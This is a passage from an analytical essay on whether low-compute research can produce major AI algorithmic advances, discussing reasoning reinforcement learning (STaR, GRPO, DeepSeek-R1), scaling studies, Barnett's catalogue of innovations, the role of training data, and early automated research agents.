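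They used the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on a single server of Google's TPU chips. On a test of common sense, GPT-J scored 72.5% with STaR and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. A fine-tuned GPT-3, 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. On grade-school mathematics, STaR only raised GPT-J's score from 5.8% to 10.7%. The mathematics experiment was the longest, and the published training schedule implies that it used about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, a 200th of the compute-poor line.

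STaR discards wrong answers, while GRPO makes them less likely. *DeepSeekMath* reports that, in tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO beat a method that only reinforced correct answers. DeepSeek then applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model, sampling 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions. One pass over those questions, at no more than 1,024 tokens per answer, would take at most about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which a university could have afforded. This estimate includes the reward model that DeepSeek still used.

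OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, showed how much reinforcement learning could improve a model's reasoning. The model reasons at length before answering and does better when it has more time to reason. OpenAI published neither the method nor the amount of compute it used, so we can't tell whether o1 counts as compute-poor research.

DeepSeek published both for its own reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model, and learned from rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, with no example solutions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to go back and check its steps. DeepSeek then trained R1, adding some fine-tuning to make the reasoning readable.

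Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Training R1 took another 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost was $294,000. The compute-poor line is about 7,000 H100-hours, so this work used roughly 20 times as much.

The $294,000 excludes the cost of training the base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training, which implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours for the base model, or $5.3 million at the same price per GPU-hour. The $294,000 total also has no entry for DeepSeek's preliminary experiments, which used A100s and a 30-billion-parameter model.

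### What small groups added

Within days of R1's release in January 2025, university researchers had reproduced parts of it. *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models to play Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The example set-up uses two GPUs. According to the project page, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to search for solutions and check them in training that cost under $30. At about $3 per H100-hour, $30 buys ten H100-hours, or 1/700 of the compute-poor line.

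The Berkeley group reproduced R1-Zero's training method on a number puzzle. They did not produce a model that could do what R1 does, so The Independent's headline, *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*, overstates the result.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) got closer to the original task by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only 8,000 mathematics problems. The model also developed long reasoning and self-checking. They had done many of the experiments before DeepSeek published R1, so a group with modest resources was independently finding the same approach. But DeepSeek had the base model and the chips to show that the approach could produce one of the world's best models.

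In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct without reinforcement learning, using 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. Even if each example had 10,000 tokens, one pass over them would take only about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. They controlled how long the model reasoned by cutting it off or by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. The model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%, and the extra reasoning raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%.

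*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) showed that the second of these results is weaker than it looks. Most of the apparent improvement with longer reasoning comes from the cut-off, because a model does badly when it has to stop early and recovers as the limit rises. Models trained like o1, by contrast, learn to use extra time to exceed their earlier best performance. Wu is an independent researcher, and the analysis required no large training run.

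Other researchers looked for mistakes in GRPO's formula. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for a question's answers, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. With 16 answers per question, the division doubles the update for a question the model gets right half the time and quadruples it for one with a single correct answer. Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division. DAPO replaces questions whose answers all get the same reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates all three methods to the group's standard deviation.

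GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens in each answer. If one wrong answer has 1,000 tokens and another has 100, each token in the longer answer gets a tenth of the penalty, which can encourage long wrong answers. Averaging over all the tokens in a group of answers removes this bias. A researcher can spot such problems by reading the formula, but measuring how much they matter takes training runs.

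In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math models improved at mathematics even when trained with random rewards, while Llama and Olmo models gained little or nothing. A random reward gives every answer an expected advantage of zero, so it carries no information about which answers are right. The training must have brought out something the Qwen models had already learned. A later paper, cited in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), attributes such gains to memorised shortcuts. These findings cast some doubt on many low-compute experiments, including the two university reproductions, because they also used Qwen2.5 models.

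### New abilities or existing ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever does more than bring out abilities a model already has. Much of the argument concerns pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, even though it could usually solve the problem before training if given enough attempts.

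*DeepSeekMath* had already reported this pattern in 2024. Reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several of the model's answers, but not pass@k. In 2025 Yue and colleagues found that a trained model's pass@256 could fall below the base model's, and argued that the training adds no reasoning capacity. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues similarly from s1 that if 1,000 examples are enough, the ability must already be in the pre-trained weights. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* found that training changed models' final outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

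*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a theoretical argument, citing a proof that no method of this kind can make progress if the base model can't produce any correct answers. As the table of advantages shows, a group with no correct answers gives no signal. But softmax gives every token some probability, so a correct answer is usually very rare rather than impossible. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, about one in 625 groups of 16 will include a success. Training on easier problems can make success more common, and the harder problem then starts to provide a signal.

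Several papers present evidence that this happens. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model had not solved in 256 attempts became solvable during training. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on problems the model could already solve lowered it, which suggests that the fall Yue and colleagues saw came from overtraining. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models build new chains of reasoning by first getting better at the individual steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after training each model on problems chosen according to what it can already solve.

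These results are compatible if ordinary training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, while longer or better-targeted training can extend them. ProRL, an earlier project, reported that a 1.5-billion-parameter model developed new solution strategies after 16,000 GPU-hours of training, more than twice the compute-poor line. A small group that trains for a day may therefore only see existing abilities become more reliable.

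### What 400,000 GPU-hours showed

Most published comparisons of reinforcement learning recipes stop early, so Khatri and colleagues tested whether the recipes that lead early stay ahead in longer runs. Six of the nine researchers listed a university, but much of the work took place at Meta and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s. That is nearly 60 times the compute-poor line even if a GB200 is counted as no faster than an H100.

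They measured the share of held-out problems solved, R, as training compute, C, increased, and fitted the curve

R = R_0 + (A − R_0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The table shows two invented recipes with R_0 = 0.2 and B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 0.61 and a C_mid of 3,000 GPU-hours.

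| GPU-hours | Fast recipe, low ceiling | Slow recipe, high ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 4,500 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 16,000 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

A group that stopped at 4,000 hours would choose the wrong recipe. Khatri and colleagues found cases of this. Small batches performed better early on but larger ones overtook them, and allowing longer answers slowed training at first but raised the best performance the model could reach.

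In the first round of tests, on a model with 8 billion parameters, two other changes raised the ceiling most. One replaced DAPO's loss with either of two newer ones, CISPO or GSPO. The other used 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The program that generates answers and the program that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities, and the extra precision reduces the mismatch. CISPO and the precision fix came from MiniMax, which was training a large model.

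Most other choices mainly affected speed. When the GPUs generated answers continuously instead of waiting for each update, training reached nearly the same ceiling much sooner. Dr. GRPO's correction made little difference, since dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all gave similar results.

The distinction between ceiling and speed is less firm than these results suggest, because the effect of a choice can depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these variants had similar ceilings. Returning to DAPO's loss, for example, mainly made training less efficient. The precision fix hardly mattered for the 8-billion-parameter model in this test but helped a larger mixture-of-experts model.

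ScaleRL contains no new methods. Its main test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, whose results closely followed a curve fitted to the first half. The curve was therefore extrapolated by a factor of two in compute, compared with 190 for Chinchilla's scaling law. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found predictions reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. It notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after the point where most groups with limited compute have to stop. Before then, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits just as well, and such a line gives no estimate of the plateau.

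Other 2026 studies examine how to allocate compute in reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds total compute roughly fixed and compares using it for larger models, more sampled answers, more updates or better feedback. Universities still take part in this work. For example, *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), on how much compute to use for sampling, relied partly on a cluster at Carnegie Mellon University.

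### Borrowed base models

Small groups could contribute because reinforcement learning starts from an existing model, and a few GPU-hours can show whether training helps. The base model must already solve some of the problems, since otherwise there are no correct answers to reinforce. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2 was too weak for STaR even on simple addition.

The strength of the base model also affects how much reinforcement learning can achieve. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, the larger mixture-of-experts model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varied both pre-training and post-training, and derived a scaling law for how extra pre-training changes the learning curve in post-training.

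Small groups can't pay for that first stage. Even for DeepSeekMath, the last 500 billion tokens of pre-training took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, not counting the training of the coding model it started from. That is twice the compute-poor line and about 26 times the estimate for a pass of GRPO. TinyZero, s1 and the 8,000-problem experiment all depended on Alibaba releasing Qwen2.5.

Some groups also trained their models on reasoning from other labs' models. The first s1 model learned from solutions generated by Google's Gemini. For the next version, s1.1, the researchers replaced them with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

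## What the whole record shows about cost, origin and size of gain

In most of the preceding cases, a small experiment showed that an idea worked, and a company with much more compute then tested it in a large model. The table compares these cases. The figures for FlashAttention, the Chinchilla scaling laws and DeepSeekMoE are Barnett's estimates. The others are rough calculations from the published experiments, and all of them leave out unreported failures.

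| Method | Origin | Discovery compute (FLOP) | Who tested it at scale | Main gain | How the gain changes with scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Stanford, Buffalo | 6 × 10^20 | Meta | Time and memory | Larger for long texts, smaller for wide models |
| LoRA | Microsoft | Probably under 10^22 | Microsoft | Memory | Falls behind when there is a lot to learn |
| QLoRA | University of Washington | Probably under 10^22 | The same group | Memory | Unclear |
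| DPO | Stanford | Probably under 10^21 | Meta | A simpler procedure | Unclear |
| Muon | Jordan's group | 5 × 10^18 for one run | Moonshot | 1.1 to 1.9 times less compute | Disputed, but shrank in the most careful test |
| Gated DeltaNet | MIT, Nvidia | Probably under 10^22 | Qwen, Moonshot | Memory and compute on long texts | Grows with text length |
| STaR | Stanford | 5 × 10^19 for the longest experiment | OpenAI and DeepSeek, with later methods | Better reasoning | Depends on the base model |
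| Chinchilla scaling laws | DeepMind | 10^23 | DeepMind | 2 to 4 times less compute | Grows |
| DeepSeekMoE | DeepSeek | 1.2 × 10^23 | DeepSeek | More parameters for the same compute | Disputed |

Seven of the nine probably took less than 10^22 FLOP to discover. Most of those seven save memory, time or effort. Muon is the only one with a measured compute-equivalent gain in pre-training, and that gain may be as small as 1.1x.

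These methods are famous, so we can't tell from them how much of a frontier model comes from research done with little compute. It is better to start from the models and trace each method they use back to its source.

### Thirty-six innovations in two frontier models

Barnett did this for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers had described their training in detail. He listed the pre-training methods used in them and in the earlier models they built on, found the paper that introduced each method, and added up the compute for every model trained in that paper. Nine of the 36 methods needed a negligible amount of compute, mostly because they perform the same calculation more efficiently.

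He then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have made with limited compute. About half would have been possible with the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half with eight H100s. A larger share, 24 of 36, falls within the compute-poor threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

The result for eight H100s is less certain, because only 23 entries have a hardware figure. Thirteen of those fit on eight H100s. Of the 13 entries with no hardware figure, ten used more than 10^22 FLOP, so most of them probably ran on larger clusters. Low FLOP also doesn't guarantee modest hardware. Of the 24 innovations under the compute-poor line, eight used more than the equivalent of eight H100s, though one was only just over. The most extreme case, a set of techniques for splitting a model across GPUs, used almost no FLOP but ran on the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

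Barnett also records whether each innovation came from a university or a company.

| | Under 10^22 FLOP | Over 10^22 FLOP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Industry | 18 | 11 | 29 |

Companies therefore produced three-quarters of the innovations that needed little compute, including the transformer. Barnett estimates that training all the models in the 2017 paper, including those used to test individual design choices, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation would do that in about three and a half hours. The researchers worked at Google, but a university group could have paid for the published experiments.

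Academic work can also require a lot of compute or hardware. Llama 3's practice of finishing training on high-quality text came from a university-led study of training data that used 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP, more than DeepMind's scaling-law experiments. Another academic contribution, a method for splitting long texts across chips, used less than 10^21 FLOP but needed hardware equal to about 400 H100s.

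Factors other than money may explain why companies produced so many of the cheap methods. Companies employ many of the most skilled researchers, and their staff know which problems arise in large models. Barnett points out that developers also cite their own work more readily, and five of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. His count by sector is therefore weak evidence of how good academics are at this kind of research.

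### Rising costs

Of the 28 innovations dated before 2024, 23 fall under the compute-poor line, compared with only one of the eight from 2024. Leaving out the entries with negligible FLOP, Barnett finds that the compute used for an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Compute per dollar improved by only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more as well as buying better chips. If the trend continued, the median innovation would use 10^24 FLOP in 2028, a hundred times the compute-poor line.

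This trend measures the compute researchers used, which may be much more than they needed. Barnett found that experiments used more FLOP where more hardware was available, and five of the eight innovations from 2024 came from DeepSeek, which had a large cluster. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown faster, at about fivefold a year, so the compute behind a typical innovation has been falling by roughly half each year as a share of a frontier run.

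Barnett's catalogue understates how much compute discovery took. He counts only published experiments, so he misses failed attempts, and he leaves out the compute used for the earlier research that a paper builds on. He also usually counts only the first paper on a method, although later tests in larger models can take more compute. Fill-in-the-middle, which trains a model to supply missing text from the words on both sides, is an exception with two entries. The original experiments used 6.55 × 10^22 FLOP, and DeepSeek's later test used 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP. For most other methods, the catalogue has no entry for the later test.

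Other gaps could bias the count either way. Barnett leaves out post-training, where DPO and STaR took little compute to discover but the largest study of reinforcement learning recipes took a lot. He also had to leave out closed models, whose developers may have found methods that took far more or far less compute to discover.

The catalogue's main limitation is that it doesn't record how much each innovation helped. The transformer counts as one innovation, and so does RMSNorm, a slightly simpler way of keeping the numbers inside a network at a standard size. If two-thirds of innovations took little compute to develop but nearly all the benefit came from the other third, the count would be misleading.

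### How much each change contributed

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the most detailed breakdown of gains. The researchers, most of them at MIT, took a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped one modern component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one. They measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern choice | Compared with | Compute-equivalent gain |
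|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each block | Normalising after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys according to position | Adding a fixed pattern for each position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer feed-forward block | GeLU, an older one | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Two older schedules | Under 1.05 |

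These gains don't simply multiply. Multiplying all the separate estimates, including the one for the change from an LSTM to an early transformer, gives a predicted 21.7-fold reduction in compute from an LSTM to a modern transformer. The measured reduction was 7.9-fold. When the researchers reversed four of the later changes at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold instead of the predicted 3.55-fold.

This is probably because the components of a design suit each other. Putting one old component into a modern design can do more harm than it did in its original design, so testing components separately exaggerates their value. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the figures of 7.9 and 1.33 come from curves fitted to many runs, while individual training runs give 5.9 and 2.7. All four figures are below the predictions, so multiplying the gains reported in separate papers can overstate the combined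 gain.

Even after adding published estimates of the gains from better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts, the researchers' total at this small scale is about 76-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. To see whether scale could explain the difference, the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and extrapolated the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023.

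The paper's first version produced a gain of more than 20,000-fold, but the current version puts the total at 3,360.

| Change | Estimated gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split between parameters and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other changes | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the estimated gains multiply. Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, most of it from the transformer. The 2.6-fold gain from everything else includes an assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts, so the other changes that the researchers tested themselves contribute very little.

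### A long extrapolation

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Training it at the study's 40 tokens per parameter would take about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of about 65,000 in compute.

Over that distance, small errors in the fitted exponents change the total greatly. The loss fell with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. By the formula for a scale-dependent gain, k grows as C^((β−α)/α), which here is C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. When the researchers made the gap between the exponents 25% larger or smaller, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that finding is more certain than the figure of 3,360.

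The division between scale-dependent and scale-invariant changes is also less sharp than it seems. An early transformer had an exponent of 0.089, which the paper treats as practically the same as 0.093. But by the same formula, the difference would add a further gain of about 1.7 times over five orders of magnitude. This would be minor next to the gain of 352 times, but larger than the 1.33 times measured from those later changes.

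Both fits also depend on how well the models were tuned. Researchers have put years of work into scaling transformers but very little into scaling LSTMs. The paper acknowledges that better settings could narrow the gap.

Scale-dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on which older algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose developers invent nothing new and train the same kind of mixture-of-experts model on more compute each year. Its efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but its advantage over a transformer without experts stays at twofold, which counts as no progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats the importance of such algorithms as weak evidence that past rates of progress are a poor basis for predicting future ones.

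### Where a gain appears and what it costs to find

Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago concluded that the largest improvements require large experiments, based on a study he had worked on, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025). The study divided well-known methods into those that help at any scale and those that mainly help with a lot of compute, and used published results to estimate the gains.

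| Method | Estimated gain in training | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20 to 50 | Scale-dependent |
| Mixture-of-experts | 7 to 11 | Scale-dependent |
| Sparse attention | 4.8 to 7 | Scale-dependent |
| Multi-query attention | About 1, but up to 12 times faster at generating text | Scale-dependent |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.7 | Scale-invariant |
| Layer normalisation | 1.67 | Scale-invariant |
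| FlashAttention | 1, but 2 to 4 times faster | Scale-invariant |

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, wrote that the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate". He suggested that scale-dependent methods had supplied perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, but gave no calculation. If the gains multiply, the estimates in the table put that share at 86 to 89% on a log scale. Josephson inferred that a software intelligence explosion would be harder to achieve than it might seem.

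Some of those estimates are shaky. The upper figure for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing the GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which differed in many ways besides mixture-of-experts. Even the lower figure is more than three times the gain that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes.

The main problem with the argument is that it conflates the scale at which a method is most useful with the scale at which somebody can discover it. Sanderson and colleagues distinguish the two, stating that their categories describe where the main benefits appear and that researchers may first identify a scale-dependent method in small experiments.

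The transformer, for example, was clearly a major advance even at small scale. The smaller of the two main models in the 2017 paper beat the best earlier English-to-German system, a combination of several models, with less than a twentieth of the training compute (3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, compared with 7.7 × 10^19). Eight H100s could finish that training run in under 20 minutes. Larger models later got more out of the design.

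Multi-query attention, introduced by Google's Noam Shazeer in 2019, also took little compute to discover. It has all attention heads share one set of keys and values instead of each storing its own, so a model with 16 heads needs a KV cache a sixteenth as large. In the original tests on a small translation model, the time to generate each token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while translation quality hardly changed. Josephson's description of the benefit at small scale as minimal is true only of training. The saving in a larger model can be calculated, so the main uncertainty was whether quality would hold up.

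The early runs with mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention used roughly as much compute as the transformer's, around 10^19 FLOP, which is about a thousandth of the compute-poor threshold. Josephson's claim is therefore wrong about the discovery of three of the four scale-dependent methods in the table.

### How well small experiments predict large ones

A small experiment is useful only if its result helps predict how larger models behave. Josephson cites an objection from Tom Davidson, who studies the possible effects of automating AI research, that researchers can extrapolate from small runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s at 40% utilisation would pass the compute-poor line in three days.

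Experiments by Sanderson and colleagues show that a simple extrapolation can fail badly. The researchers trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, each for 50,000 steps, and calculated how much each method reduced the compute needed.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
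| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embedding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The supposedly scale-invariant gains shrank sharply from the smaller model to the larger one. If the gain from rotary embedding kept falling at the same rate, it would disappear at about 230 million parameters, yet Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both use the method with hundreds of billions of parameters. Two model sizes are too few to separate a real trend from the effects of tuning and of stopping every run after the same number of steps. The results also don't establish a large scale-dependent gain, because neither scale-dependent method beat the baseline, and the group didn't test the transformer against an older design or train any mixture-of-experts models.

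More careful experiments can predict much more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* detected a difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers using eight V100s for three days, which is about 10^20 FLOP at 40% utilisation, or a hundredth of the compute-poor line. Yet the paper argues that limits on compute would make scale-dependent methods harder to find, because they may look unimpressive in small models. Porian's group had similar success with the Chinchilla law, though they knew what answer to expect.

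A difference in slope is easier to detect when it is large. The transformer's advantage doubled with each roughly sixfold increase in compute, which is easy to distinguish from the variation between runs. Muon's advantage is much smaller, and researchers still disagree about how it changes with scale. The transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention were large single improvements, so they were probably easier to find with little compute than most methods are. If future progress consists mainly of gains of 10 or 20%, small experiments will be less reliable.

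Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. It adds that RLHF and reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2. STaR supports this, since it failed with GPT-2 but worked with GPT-J.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of Josephson's claim. Researchers with little compute can find even very large improvements, but they also produce many false leads, and telling the two apart often takes large runs. Later versions of an idea can also take a lot of compute to develop. Barnett puts grouped-query attention, which succeeded multi-query attention and is used in Llama 3, at 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. That is still under the compute-poor line, but DeepSeek's refinement of mixture-of-experts took about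 60 times as much.

### Differences between developers

Published methods are only part of what makes a model efficient. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the rest. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much each score depended on training compute, release period and developer, and treated the remainder as specific to the model.

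The method converts every effect into an equivalent amount of compute. Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. With compute and developer held constant, the log-odds were 0.69 higher for models from the last period, mid-2024 to early 2025, than for models from the first. Over roughly two years, progress shared across developers therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

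Differences between developers were larger, with the most efficient developers needing up to 61 times less compute than the study's baseline group of small developers. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date.

At the frontier, however, compute mattered most. The best model in the first period was Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last was GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B. They attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to scale.

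That 5,000-fold increase is doubtful. It implies that training GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times as much as the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size or training data, and the study relies on outside estimates for such models. If the true figure were ten times lower, scale would explain less of the improvement, and GPT-4.5 would no longer look so inefficient for its compute. The researchers still found scale to be the main factor when they repeated the analysis without these estimates, including the one for GPT-4.5.

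The gains in smaller models may depend on compute that the estimates leave out. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guesses, fell 50-fold. The most efficient model to reach that score was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is under the compute-poor line. But Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking a larger model and training it to imitate the original, and the estimate appears to leave out the compute for the larger model.

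The same problem affects other models trained by distillation, which means learning from a stronger model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute. Some of the differences that Mertens and colleagues attribute to developers may therefore come from distillation. Small groups can also distill stronger models, as the s1 researchers did with Gemini and DeepSeek-R1, but distillation alone does little to advance the frontier.

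A list of published innovations misses a lot. In the full sample, compute explained about a third of the variation in scores, and almost half remained unexplained after allowing for release period and developer. None of this shows what the developers' private methods cost to discover.

### How much of the progress is better data

Better training data may account for much of what the catalogues miss. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data has contributed more than new architectures or optimizers. Epoch AI, summarising the case, notes that developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do, and that they now spend billions of dollars a year on data. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If software improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a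 million times as efficient, and its changes in architecture alone seem unable to explain a gain that large.

Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one publicly known training recipe and one public text dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers trained models on the different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

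At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 training text with the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute. Replacing the 2019 recipe (architecture, optimizer and settings) with the 2025 one was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. The multiplier from data was therefore about three times as large as the one from the recipe.

The two gains overlap more than those figures suggest. Patel and Han report a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years, whereas independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold. They describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a separate effect for each recipe and each collection explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The scores can fit that pattern even when the compute gains don't multiply, and the compute gains didn't multiply in the tests of transformer components either.

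The result may not hold for frontier models. A small model benefits from seeing only the best text because it has little capacity, but a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality than with many repetitions of a small, clean collection. Many architectural changes are also worth more than their measured efficiency suggests, because they make it possible to build larger models, handle longer texts or keep training stable. Averages over ten benchmarks are noisy, and the experiments didn't test synthetic data, which is now common at the leading companies.

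Data and architecture can also contribute at different times. Millidge regards 2022 to 2024 as mainly a period of larger models and datasets, but sees signs that algorithms began to matter more in 2025. He cites reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's more compact form of attention and the adoption of Muon.

If data is responsible for a large share of progress, many useful experiments could be small. Patel and Han report a comment from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by changing the text, training a model and measuring the result. The 49 combinations in Patel and Han's main comparison, at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP each, would take about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or a 65th of the compute-poor line.

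Larger tests of data cost much more and may show smaller gains. The academic study behind Llama 3's use of high-quality text at the end of training is also the largest data experiment in Barnett's catalogue. It reports a tenfold efficiency gain for its own collection. But according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the older web collections compared were within a factor of three of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP.

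## How automated researchers perform on small compute budgets

AI agents can now run experiments of the size a university group can afford, and several studies have measured how well they do. In most of these studies, the agents had a score to improve, such as a model's loss or training time, and could try hundreds of changes. They often improved the score quickly, and in a few cases did better than people had. Agents did much worse in one study that gave them an open research question instead.

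### Searching with a score

Automated search for training methods is older than today's agents. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) links its work to neural architecture search, in which a program assembles networks from a fixed set of parts and keeps the ones that score best. In 2024, the DiscoPOP project had a language model write replacements for the DPO loss as code. The researchers trained a model with each loss and gave the language model the scores to guide its next attempt. One of the resulting losses, also called DiscoPOP, blends the logistic function that DPO uses with an exponential one.

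Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) leaves the agent free to change much more. As VentureBeat describes it, the agent repeats three steps:

1. Read the training code and propose a change, such as a new learning rate or a different number of layers.
2. Make the change and train a small model, typically for five minutes on one GPU.
3. Keep the change if the loss improves, and undo it otherwise.

In two days, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, according to Fortune (2026). At five minutes each, 700 experiments take about 58 GPU-hours, less than a hundredth of the compute-poor line. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. But that model was still small, so the test is weak evidence about frontier training.

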